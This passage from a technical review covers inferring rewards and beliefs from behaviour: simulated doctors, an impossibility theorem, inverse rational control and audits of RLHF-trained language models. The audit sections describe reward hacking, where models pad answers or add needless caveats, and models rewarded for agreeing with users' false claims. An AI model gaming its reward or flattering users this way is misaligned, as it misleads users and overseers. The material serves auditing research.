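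| Two-stage, without a reward | 83.2 ± 3.0 | 125.4 ± 18.4 | 3.80 ± 0.19 |
| Joint, with a reward | 84.9 ± 8.3 | 62.8 ± 7.5 | 3.12 ± 0.41 |
| Joint, without a reward (INTERPOLE) | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.6 | 2.14 ± 0.51 |
| Recurrent neural network trained to imitate | – | 191.8 ± 78.8 | 2.22 ± 0.45 |

INTERPOLE correctly estimated the doctor's threshold for declaring a patient healthy at about 90%. The two-stage method without a reward estimated it at about 70%. It also predicted stopping times noticeably worse, as one would expect if mixed results expose the difference. The neural network, which does not represent beliefs, predicted stopping times almost as well as INTERPOLE.

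The joint method with a reward did no better than the two-stage methods at recovering the doctor's beliefs, although it had done better when the doctor understood the test. Its sampler draws new error rates from what the test results alone imply. With 1,000 patients, nearly all of those draws would be close to the true 40%, so the sampler would hardly ever try the 20% that the doctor believes in. (The doubts about whether these chains ran long enough apply here too.)

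INTERPOLE's likelihood also includes the test results, which pull its estimate towards the truth. The small mismatch suggests that the doctor's actions had more influence than the test results in this experiment, but the method does not guarantee this. Adding patients would not change which has more influence, because each patient adds both kinds of evidence.

Hüyük and colleagues also had to supply the methods with what the doctor believed before the first test. They found that, without this information, a change in the initial belief could offset a change in the error rates. A doctor who understands the test but thinks that 80% of patients are healthy starts at odds of 4 to 1. Two negatives multiply the odds by 1.5² = 2.25, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. The doctor who starts at even odds and misjudges the test reaches the same confidence. INTERPOLE could separate belief from tolerance here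 because the analyst knew the starting belief, knew that patients' conditions do not change, and assumed that the doctor updates by Bayes' theorem. The simulated doctor also chose actions by the same kind of rule that INTERPOLE fits.

### Any reward fits some way of choosing

Without assumptions of this kind, no amount of behaviour would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, so it contains the person's false beliefs as well as their short-sightedness and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

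p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner returns π when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return π. The theorem is stated for visible states, but a state can include the whole history, so the result also covers experts who act on beliefs.

This ambiguity is worse than the ones in earlier sections. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that if an expert is optimal, an analyst can in principle resolve most of the uncertainty about the reward by watching the expert in enough different environments. They argue that watching more environments need not help if the expert may be irrational in an unknown way. In their setting, an analyst who knows the environment and the expert's complete policy still cannot rule out any reward.

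Behaviour alone cannot show whether a person's reward is R or −R, so an assistant that acts on the person's behalf risks a large loss. A policy's shortfall is the difference between its value and that of the best policy for the same reward. For any reward R and any policy the assistant follows, the shortfalls under R and −R add up to the difference in value under R between the best and worst policies. At least one of the two shortfalls must therefore be half that difference or more.

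An analyst might try to rule out the absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
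2. Several useless pairs take only a few extra lines of program once the policy is known. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises the immediate reward.
3. These useless pairs are therefore among the simplest of all.

Reversing the sign of the reward in the true pair, and making the planner try to minimise it, gives another pair of almost the same length. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a doctor who tries to cure patients and sometimes fails from one who tries to keep them ill and usually fails.

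This depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as "reverse the sign" are short, which seems fair.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the useless ones, and they support this with examples. When people were asked to think of the last digits of their social security number, the digits affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's reward and planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, so behaviour alone is not enough to determine which account is right. Even if the conjecture were false and the sensible explanation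 were as simple as the useless ones, simplicity would not favour it, and the mirror image would remain.

### What an analyst can add

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an analyst can build in some of them.

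One option is to limit how the expert may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann say that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with specific planning biases, including hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that.

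Suppose a person values a salad at 10 and a cake at 6, and divides each value by 1 plus the delay in minutes. The bakery is three minutes away and the salad bar is five. At home, the salad is worth 10/6 = 1.7 and the cake 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets out for the salad. At the bakery door, the cake is worth 6 and the salad, two minutes further on, is worth 10/3 = 3.3, so the person buys the cake.

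If this happens every day, an analyst who uses the softmax rule will conclude that the person prefers cake, because the rule allows for random slips but not for the same slip every time. Hyperbolic discounting is another possible explanation, and further behaviour can test it. If the person orders lunch an hour ahead, both dishes have the same delay, so a hyperbolic discounter who prefers salad will order salad, whereas someone who prefers cake will order cake. The analyst can tell the explanations apart because there are only a few candidate biases, each with a known formula.

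A looser assumption is that people are roughly rational. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a 2019 conference submission, starts with a softmax planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a promising first try. Wei and colleagues make the same type of assumption, since their prior on the accuracy of the expert's model treats large mistakes about the world as unlikely.

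Another option is to watch the expert in several settings and assume that something stays the same across them. Suppose the doctor from BIAS moves to a clinic where everyone knows that 80% of patients are healthy. If the doctor understands the test and is content to be 69% sure, the doctor will test no one. If the doctor overrates the test and wants to be 90% sure, the doctor will test each patient at least once and stop if the first result is negative, since that raises the doctor's confidence to 92%.

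The theorem still applies to this comparison. A planner that makes the doctor careless in the first clinic and careful in the second could fit both records. The second clinic helps only if the analyst assumes that the doctor's tolerance for error and opinion of the test were the same in both clinics. This assumption is usually reasonable over a few weeks, but less so if the clinics treat different diseases or the second one penalises missed diagnoses.

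### Rational, but with the wrong model

Inverse rational control assumes that the expert plans soundly and that all the mistakes are in the expert's model of the world. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies an early version of the approach to a foraging task. It contrasts the approach with work that infers only rewards, and with work that infers only the world model and takes the reward as given.

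Kwon, Schrater and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020). They use one set of parameters, φ, for how the task really works, which the experimenter knows, and a separate set, θ, for the animal's reward and how the animal believes the task works. Makino and Takeuchi's joint method instead uses a single set of dynamics for both the world and the expert's view of it.

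To do the planning in advance, the method trains one neural network that receives θ as an input along with the current belief, with a new θ in each training episode. The analyst then fits θ to the recorded behaviour. The record contains the animal's position and actions but not what it sensed, so the algorithm draws 50 possible sequences of observations, runs the belief update on each, and changes θ to increase

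Σ_t [log O(o_t | s_t; θ) + log π(a_t | b_t; θ)]

averaged over the 50 sequences. It then draws new observations with the new θ and repeats the process. The true transition probabilities drop out of the sum because they depend only on φ.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task from existing neuroscience experiments, in which an animal in virtual reality has to catch a firefly that blinks once at a random place on the ground and disappears. The animal steers towards the remembered spot and gets a reward if it stops close enough. The ground texture shows how fast the animal is moving but offers no landmarks, so the animal has to add up its own movements to keep track of its position. An animal that stops too early may overestimate its speed, or it may not think the last few steps are worth the effort.

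In Kwon and colleagues' test, the estimates closely matched the true parameters, but the subject was a simulated agent that satisfied the rationality assumption. They had no other method to compare with because none existed for this kind of task. They present the simulation as a necessary check before applying the method to animals, whose true parameters nobody knows.

Their set-up also excludes the doctor's mistake in BIAS. The observation probabilities depend on θ alone, so the same numbers determine both how noisy the animal's senses are and how noisy it thinks they are. The animal can therefore be wrong about how its movements work, but not about how reliable its senses are. An analyst could give the two noise levels separate parameters, but would then have one more thing to disentangle.

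Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour alone, so evidence from inside the decision-maker would help. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), by Wu, Kwon and colleagues, uses inverse rational control to infer an agent's changing beliefs from its behaviour, then looks for those beliefs in its neural activity. Pitkow, one of the team, describes a demonstration on an artificial neural network trained to forage. The team inferred what a rational agent would have been thinking at each moment and recovered the properties of the network that implemented those thoughts. A match between inferred beliefs and neural activity supports the inference in a way that actions alone could not. It would be more convincing in a brain, because nobody trained the brain to maximise a known reward.

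### Needing the light or liking it

Straub and colleagues study a different ambiguity, about whether an agent goes where the information is because its senses are poor or because it enjoys being there. The equivalent in the tiger problem would be an expert who listens a lot, either because it is unsure where the tiger is or because it likes listening.

Their example is a standard test known as the light-dark domain. An agent moves around a room and has to end up at a target. It sees its own position with an error that grows with the distance from a lamp at horizontal position 5:

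y = x + σ |x₁ − 5| w

The true position is x, its horizontal part is x₁, w is random noise, and σ sets how poor the agent's vision is. The agent's objective penalizes movement and missing the target at the end. It may also include a penalty of c(x₁ − 5)² at every step, so if c is positive, the agent likes being near the lamp for its own sake. Either a large σ or a large c could make the agent walk to the lamp before turning back to the target.

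Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories with σ = 0.2 and c = 0, so the agent went to the lamp only to see better. Their method's estimates of σ and c were close to these values. A comparison method based on maximum causal entropy, which did not model the agent's perception, also found the target but wrongly attributed the detour to a preference for the lamp's side of the room.

An agent that goes to the light to find out where it is should behave differently from one that simply likes the light. The first can leave as soon as it knows its position, while the second has a reason to stay. Poor vision also scatters the end points around the target, which a preference for light does not do. A method that computes the probability of the whole path, including its variability, can use both differences.

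Straub and colleagues also measured how accurately they could recover four numbers at once: the penalty for effort, the penalty for arriving too fast, the noise in the agent's movements and the noise in its senses. They tried 100 random settings per task, with 50 trajectories each. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value.

| Simulated task | With a model of perception | Comparison method |
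|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11 | 93 |
| Walking to a target | 31 | 199 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12 | 221 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41 | 382 |

Part of the gap arises because neither method is given the agent's control signals, such as muscle commands, and the comparison method has to use estimates instead. In the reaching task, though, the comparison method still estimated the noise badly when it was given the true signals.

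Straub and colleagues call reaching and walking human behavioural tasks, but all the data are simulated. The agents know how noisy their own senses are, so the tests show only that an analyst can separate poor vision from an unusual goal. Separating a false belief about one's vision from an unusual goal is harder. In both cases, the analyst must know the form of the movement equations, the noise and the costs, and have only a few numbers left to estimate. Straub and colleagues expect ambiguous solutions as the number of unknowns grows, and suggest using Bayesian methods to detect them.

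The problem becomes easier if the reward is known. *Decision-Theoretic Learning of Human Perception in Uncertain Environments*, by Alali, Lan and colleagues, infers how a rescuer perceives a maze, assuming that the rescuer wants to reach injured people. Five squares are uncertain, which gives 32 possible layouts. The method trains an agent for each layout and compares how well each agent explains a series of noisy position readings. Over 100 steps, it gave the true layout a higher probability than either of two simpler methods did. Here too the behaviour was simulated, and each rescuer had trained in the layout it was moving through, so none had a false picture of the maze. If one had, the same calculation would have returned the layout it believed in, provided that the rescuer really wanted to reach the injured.

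### Beliefs that depend on what someone could see

Cognitive scientists use Bayesian theory of mind to explain how people make these judgements. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues returned to it in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). According to *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), models of this kind can reproduce people's inferences in simple settings. This is evidence about how people infer beliefs and goals, but it doesn't show that their inferences are correct.

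The calculation sums over everything the observer doesn't know. For a belief b, given the state s and the action a,

P(b | s, a) ∝ Σ P(a | b, g) P(b | b′, o) P(o | s) P(b′) P(g)

where the sum runs over goals g, observations o and earlier beliefs b′. The factor P(o | s) does much of the work of separating beliefs from goals. It says what the person could see from where they stood. If someone walks past a visible bottle of wine and keeps searching, they are probably not looking for wine. If they open an empty cupboard, they probably did not know it was empty.

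A belief in such a model can be false because the person missed something, but not usually because they misjudged evidence they saw, the way the doctor in BIAS did. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, for example, models a person who at first believes an object could be in any of its possible locations, and who rules locations out as they look into them.

Earlier models of this type needed a researcher to decide which mental states to include. AutoToM leaves that to a language model. The language model reads a story or a description of a video, suggests a few possible values for each hidden quantity, and estimates each of the probabilities in the formula. The system then computes the answer and scores its own model by

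U = −H − α × (number of hidden variables)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, and α is a small penalty for complexity. If U is too low, the system adds another variable, such as a goal, or looks further back in time.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya wants to make a beautiful bouquet and sees some fresh roses. A monkey nibbles the petals without her noticing, and she then uses those roses in the bouquet. AutoToM's first model contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 0.5 that she thinks they are fresh. AutoToM then adds her action and goal to the model. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged, so Kavya must think they are fresh.

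The inference depends on knowing her goal, which the story states. A florist who knew about the monkey and wanted to get rid of damaged stock would have done the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about what people in stories and videos want and believe. They compared it with GPT-4o, the language model that AutoToM uses, answering on its own. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

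| Benchmark | AutoToM | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 88.3 | 77.0 |
| BigToM | 86.9 | 82.4 |
| MMToM-QA | 75.5 | 44.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | 81.4 | 63.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 72.5 | 50.0 |
| All | 80.9 | 63.4 |

When Zhang and colleagues specified the variables by hand instead, the overall score was 82.7%, so choosing them automatically lowered the score only slightly. The largest gain was on MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about videos of a person searching for things in a simulated home. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity* scored 81.3% on the same questions, and people scored 93.0%. That planner uses a small language model, trained on 1,000 labelled videos from the same simulator, to correct the predictions of a much larger one. The labels include the simulated people's goals and beliefs. Learning from these labels is a legitimate way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, as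 long as the people in the test act like those in the training videos.

High scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a system could separate beliefs from goals in a hospital archive, because each benchmark question has one correct answer, set by whoever wrote the story or the simulator. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and its successors have long surpassed it. AutoToM's criterion for a good model favors confident answers. This could be harmful in a hospital archive, because if a misunderstood test and a high tolerance for error explain the records equally well, the correct answer is an uncertain one.

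### What economists assume

Economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, using methods called dynamic discrete choice. In their August 2026 review, Rawat and Rust compare that work with inverse reinforcement learning and find that both fields assume people are rational, meaning that their choices maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. People who are rational in this sense can still hold false beliefs, so an analyst must also make an assumption about what they believe, the simplest being that their beliefs are correct.

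That assumption matters a great deal when predicting how people would respond to a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. The researchers estimated consumers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

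Suppose car buyers underestimated how much they would spend on fuel. They would buy less fuel-efficient cars than if they knew the true cost. An analyst who assumed they knew the true cost would conclude that they care little about running costs, and would predict only a small response to a higher fuel tax. The analyst would also expect no response to a label showing each car's annual fuel bill, although the label might change what many people buy.

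## What have recovered rewards been used to explain?

A recovered reward can be useful even if nobody can prove that it matches what the expert wants. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, claim only that the reward describes what a decision-maker in effect prioritizes, however they actually think. To be useful, that description has to show something that a table of the recorded actions does not. Researchers have tried to use recovered rewards this way with simulated doctors, users who disagree with a planning program, and language models.

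### Diagnosing before it is too late

Active sensing is the problem of choosing which tests to run, when to stop and what to conclude. In the medical version, the hidden state θ is the patient's disease. At each step the doctor either orders a test λ and sees its result ω, or settles on a diagnosis. A complication, which Jarrett and van der Schaar call the deadline, can end the process first. Its timing is unknown, but the doctor's choices affect it, because its probability at each step, p(θ, λ), depends on both the disease and the test.

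The doctor's loss has three parts:

loss = w_acc(θ) × [wrong diagnosis in time] + w_late(θ) × [complication came first] + Σ_t w_test(λ_t) c(λ_t)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happened and 0 otherwise, and c(λ) is the known price of a test. The analyst wants to infer a separate cost weight for each test and a separate accuracy weight for each disease, since missing a lethal disease is presumably worse than missing a harmless one.

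The belief update needs one extra factor. A patient who gets through a risky test without a complication is less likely to have the disease that makes complications common. If q(ω | θ, λ) is the probability of the result, the new belief is

b′(θ) = (1 − p(θ, λ)) q(ω | θ, λ) b(θ) / total

In POMDP terms, the deadline is an extra state that the patient never leaves, and not having reached it counts as an observation.

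This factor can change the explanation. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a severe or a mild disease. The severe one leads to a complication on 20% of days and the mild one on 2%. After five days of uninformative tests, the lack of complications alone has lowered the doctor's belief in the severe disease from 0.5 to 0.27, because the probability of five days without a complication is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 for the severe disease and 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 for the mild one. A doctor who then diagnoses the mild disease may consider missing the severe one up to 2.8 times as bad as missing the mild one. An analyst who left out the survival factor would put the belief at 0.5 and conclude that the doctor considers missing the severe disease no worse than missing the mild one.

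An optimal doctor compares the expected loss of the two kinds of action:

diagnose d now: Σ_θ≠d w_acc(θ) b(θ)

order test λ: w_test(λ) c(λ) + Σ_θ p(θ, λ) b(θ) w_late(θ) + Σ_ω P(ω, no complication | b, λ) L(b′)

L(b′) is the lowest expected loss from the next belief onwards. The equations have exactly one solution even without a discount factor, because every test carries some risk of a complication, so the process must end. The beliefs at which the doctor should stop form one convex region for each disease, around certainty in that disease. In an example with three diseases, the optimal doctor commits most readily to the one that is worst to miss.

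Jarrett and van der Schaar describe the choice of test as a balance between "surprise" and "suspense", after allowing for the test's cost. Surprise is the expected reduction in the remaining loss, counting only results that arrive in time. Suspense is the probability of completing the test without a complication, weighted by w_late. A single choice can show how a doctor weighs the two. Suppose two diseases are equally likely and there is time for only one test. A blood test is right 70% of the time and carries almost no risk. A biopsy is right 95% of the time but causes a complication in 10% of patients. If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and both tests are free, the expected loss is 0.30 for the blood test and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 w_late for the biopsy. A doctor who orders the biopsy presumably considers a complication less than 2.55 times as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

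The inference uses the Bayesian method from earlier sections, with a softmax policy and MCMC. The sampler moves between neighbouring points on a grid where each weight is a multiple of 0.05 between 0 and 1. The analyst can also replace the optimal strategy with another, such as looking only one step ahead or always choosing the most informative test, and compare how well each strategy explains the record.

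### What the simulated doctors cared about

In the first of three inverse experiments, a simulated doctor checks whether a patient has another illness that could complicate surgery. The doctor gave a weight of 0.75 to missing such an illness and 0.25 to reporting one that isn't there, so it favoured clearing a patient only when it was more than 75% sure the patient had no such illness. With data from 300 patients, the posterior concentrated around the true weights. Counting the doctor's errors would not have revealed these weights, because an error can be rare either because the doctor gives it a high weight or because the test makes it easy to avoid.

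The second experiment looked for prescription bias. One simulated hospital favoured one of two tests for the same disease, and the rest of its network did not. With 300 patients from the hospital and 1,000 from the network, the inferred cost weights differed clearly between the two tests at the hospital and hardly at all elsewhere. In a real network, comparing how often each hospital orders each test would be less conclusive evidence of bias, since the hospitals may treat different patients. The model accounts for this by evaluating which test was worth ordering at each belief.

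A low cost weight doesn't explain why the hospital favours the test. It could reflect a financial incentive, which Jarrett and van der Schaar mention as a known influence on prescriptions, or a broken machine in the other laboratory. It could also reflect a mistaken belief about the test's accuracy, because the method assumes everyone knows the true error rates.

In the third experiment, the doctor looked only one step ahead, but the analyst interpreted its choices as if it were optimal. The short-sighted doctor had different thresholds for committing to each diagnosis, and the analyst recovered these as different accuracy weights. Jarrett and van der Schaar see this as a strength, since it puts doctors who reason differently on a common scale. They concede that the mismatch can't be too large, since weights inferred from a doctor who chose at random would be meaningless.

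All the decision-makers in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what the method could detect in a hospital but are not yet evidence about real doctors' priorities. The method also requires the analyst to know the tests' error rates and the risks of complications, and it assumes that errors in repeated tests are independent.

The weights are easy to interpret because Jarrett and van der Schaar built the loss from parts that doctors already talk about. They contrast this with a 2018 study of cancer screening by Petousis and colleagues, which learned a reward for "being in" each hypothesis about the patient. Such a reward may help to imitate a doctor's decisions, but it is hard to say what it would mean to a doctor.

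### When a user disagrees with a planner

An explanation can be much cruder when the user is there to correct it. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) considers a program that plans in a POMDP and a person who has to approve its decisions. When the person would have decided differently, the program searches for a difference in priorities that would explain the disagreement.

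Both sides are supposed to agree on the reward's features and to differ only in the weights φ. The program has weights φ_a and proposes action a_a at belief b, while the user proposes a_h. The method then solves

minimise over φ: Σ_i |φ_i − φ_a,i|

subject to Q_φ(b, a_h) ≥ Q_φ(b, a_a) and φ ≥ 0

Kraske and colleagues look for the smallest change of priorities that makes the user's action at least as good as the program's. The resulting weights are the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior centred on the program's own weights, if the user never makes mistakes and considers only these two actions. They penalize weights that violate this condition and search with the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidate weights, keeps the best and draws new ones near them. DESPOT, an online POMDP solver, estimates the actions' Q-values.

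The example is a heating and air-conditioning company with two repairpeople and three locations. The hidden state includes whether each location has a mechanical, electrical or coolant fault. Reports identify a fault correctly only half the time. If a fault lasts too long, the company pays a penalty of 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others. It pays the repairpeople 5 and 4 per job. At the fifth step, with faults at all three locations, the program sends both repairpeople to location 1. The user would rather send one to location 1 and the other to location 2.

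All five of the program's weights are 1. The method returns 0.680 for the penalty at location 1, 1.007 for location 2, and values within 0.001 of 1 for location 3 and the two wages. The program can then tell the user, "You seem to value the penalty at Location 1 at 70%," meaning 70% of the program's own weight. The program could not have determined from the proposal alone which of its five weights to discuss.

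The new weight makes the penalty at location 1 worth 170, still well above 125, so the user may agree that location 1 matters most and only think that the program gives it too much weight. Any lower weight would presumably explain the proposal too, because the method stops at the point where the two actions tie. A weight of about 1.5 on location 2 would also explain it, if the trade-off between these two locations is all that matters. The method selects 0.68 on location 1 only because it is closer to the program's weights.

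Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that one action is rarely enough to estimate the user's true weights precisely, especially if they differ greatly from the program's. They suggest several rounds of explanation and feedback.

The user might also share the program's priorities but understand the situation differently. Either repairperson fixes most faults at the first attempt, but the user may overestimate how often and so see no point in sending both. The method can't represent this difference, because it evaluates both actions with the program's belief and dynamics. The message about location 1 would then be wrong, although the user could say so. Kraske and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and did not test whether such messages help people.

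### Language models with a known reward

Language models are an unusual case because many of them were trained on a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the language model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Outsiders usually can't inspect the reward model. The language model may also have learned unintended ways to score well, such as padding its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

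Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show why comparing a model before and after training can reveal the reward. RLHF typically penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. The best possible result of such training is

P_new(o | x) ∝ P_old(o | x) exp(R(x, o) / η)

where x is the prompt, o is the output and η sets the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives

R(x, o) / η = log P_new(o | x) − log P_old(o | x) + a term that depends only on the prompt

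Suppose the old model refused a request 10% of the time and answered it 90% of the time, and the new one refuses 30% of the time and answers 70% of the time. The reward for refusing must then be higher than the reward for answering by ln(0.3/0.1) − ln(0.7/0.9) = 1.35, in units of η. Long texts have too many possible outputs to count, so Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the new model's output from a set of five, where the other four came from the old model. The score that does this best is the reward in the formula, up to the term for the prompt.

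Such a reward restates how training changed the model's behaviour, much as the log-probability reward in an earlier section restates a policy. To explain anything, it needs a simpler description. To get one, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the reward network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward then becomes a weighted sum of those features, and GPT-4o labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it most.

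The method needs a few hundred examples of reward hacking to find the features behind it, and selects those that contribute unusually strongly to the reward in these examples. For a model that wrote overlong answers, it found 22 such features: 8 for verbosity, 6 for restating things, 5 for unnecessary caveats and 3 for padding with lists. An auditor would already have noticed the length, but could use the features to tell apart several habits that the reward had encouraged. Because it needs examples, the method can't look for kinds of hacking that nobody has thought of.

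Two earlier studies come from a group at Imperial College London. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained small models to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then fitted a linear reward that had to score non-toxic outputs of the trained model above toxic outputs of the original, with double the penalty for getting a pair the wrong way round. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, made the approach Bayesian. They give the reward weights a Gaussian prior and use

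P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

where θ now stands for the reward weights, o⁺ and o⁻ are outputs of the trained and the original model for the same prompt, φ is a list of features from a frozen language model, and α is a fixed temperature parameter. Variational inference then gives each weight a mean and a variance.

| Study | Audited models | What counts as an action | Accuracy of the inferred reward |
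|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Each token | 84% and 89% at telling toxic from non-toxic sentences |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70 million to 8 billion parameters | A whole output | 75% and 77% at picking the trained model's output (two Llama models) |
| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | A whole output | 84% to 88% agreement with the true reward about which of two outputs is better |

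The three accuracy figures measure different things and aren't comparable. The models are also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks because Joselowitz and colleagues chose the training pairs by toxicity, which gave the method much of the answer in advance. An auditor who did not know what a model had been trained to do could not pick pairs this way. The recovered rewards also agreed with the toxicity labels slightly more often than the true reward did. That is good for detecting toxicity, but it shows that the method found a somewhat different reward from the one used to train the model.

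*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, concentrates on the pairs that an inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and reports better results than earlier methods at recovering a detoxification reward. Those pairs carry the most information because competing rewards differ on them, as they did on the tiger expert's second decision to listen.

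### Do these methods represent beliefs?

None of these three methods for auditing RLHF represents a hidden state or a belief. Joselowitz and colleagues treat the text so far as the complete state, and the other two methods treat the prompt as the complete state. This does little harm for toxicity, but it matters more if a model assures a user that a false claim is true. The model may have the facts wrong, or training may have rewarded agreement with users. All three methods would give the agreeable answer a high reward in either case.

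Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, do estimate beliefs. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a text grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to estimate where the model believed it was and whether it had the key. Separately, they inferred a value for each state from 3,194 of the model's moves, using a softmax rule that compares the squares it could move to next.

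Combining the two shows how much a move falls short, and why. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the key being on its right and 30% to it being on its left. Moving towards the key has a value of 1 and moving away has a value of 0. If the model moves left, its expected shortfall is 0.7. Of this, 0.3 is due to uncertainty, since even moving right, the best move, would have a 30% chance of being wrong. The other 0.4 is the belief-action gap, which the model could have avoided by moving right.

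When Okcu and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning first, the average gap was 0.47. After reasoning, it was 0.27, although the probes had become worse at reading the model's position. In three cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that it blocked the way, and a log of the moves would show only the collision.

The inferred values are unreliable, however. They predicted 29% of moves in held-out states before reasoning and 45% after it, while a random guess among four directions would get 25%. The two gaps are also harder to compare because they rest on separately fitted values. Okcu and colleagues caution that the values are not the model's true value function, and that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

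Their set-up is also not a POMDP, since the model is given the whole grid at every step. The beliefs concern how well it reads the grid. They infer the values from the true positions, not the estimated beliefs, so if the model misread its position and moved the wrong way, the fit would count this as a preference. Avoiding that would require averaging over the estimated belief when inferring the values, as the POMDP methods do.

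### How far the posterior supports an explanation

An analyst with a posterior over rewards should assert only what holds in nearly all of the sampled rewards. If the weight on a missed illness exceeds the weight on a false alarm in 97% of samples, the analyst can say so. But if the ratio of the two weights ranges from 1.5 to 8 across samples, the analyst shouldn't say that the doctor considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm.

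Joselowitz and colleagues had no posterior, but their training run produced 60 rewards, one after each pass through the data. They compare eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some gave high scores to non-toxic text, and others gave very low scores to toxic text. They suggest that these reflect different human preferences, from which a user could choose. But adding the same number to every output's reward turns one kind into the other without changing which outputs the model should favour. All eight rewards score non-toxic text higher than toxic text, and the data support little beyond that.

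A narrowing posterior doesn't show that the recovered reward is right, so other tests are needed. Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds, use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next, and treat its steady contraction as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous. In their model, each new pair adds a non-negative amount to the precision of every weight (1 divided by its variance), so a correctly fitted posterior would contract even if someone had swapped the two outputs in half of the pairs at random.

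The same caution applies to the finding that the reward's variance rises almost in step with an output's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. The variance of a linear reward is

Var R(o) = Σ_i σ_i² φ_i(o)²

where σ_i² is the variance of weight i. Bou and colleagues had rescaled the features to average zero over the training data, so this formula is itself a measure of distance from a typical output. It is still a useful warning. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance separated the resulting outputs from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58. But the variance can't reveal that the reward has the wrong form, for instance because it is linear or lacks a feature that mattered.

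### Tests of faithfulness

The most direct test is to train a model on a known reward and see whether the method recovers it. Beigi and colleagues did this with five reward models. The rank correlation between the true and recovered rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and 89% to 93% of the outputs in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. Agreement at the top is important because training pushes a model toward the top-ranked outputs, which is where reward hacking occurs.

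Researchers test the recovered reward indirectly by training the original model on it and comparing the result with the audited model. In Beigi and colleagues' study, a judge preferred the retrained model's outputs to the audited model's 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected of identical models, compared with 18% for the original model. But direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same pairs without producing a separate reward, reached 49.6%, so a model can reproduce the behaviour without anyone having extracted an explanation of it.

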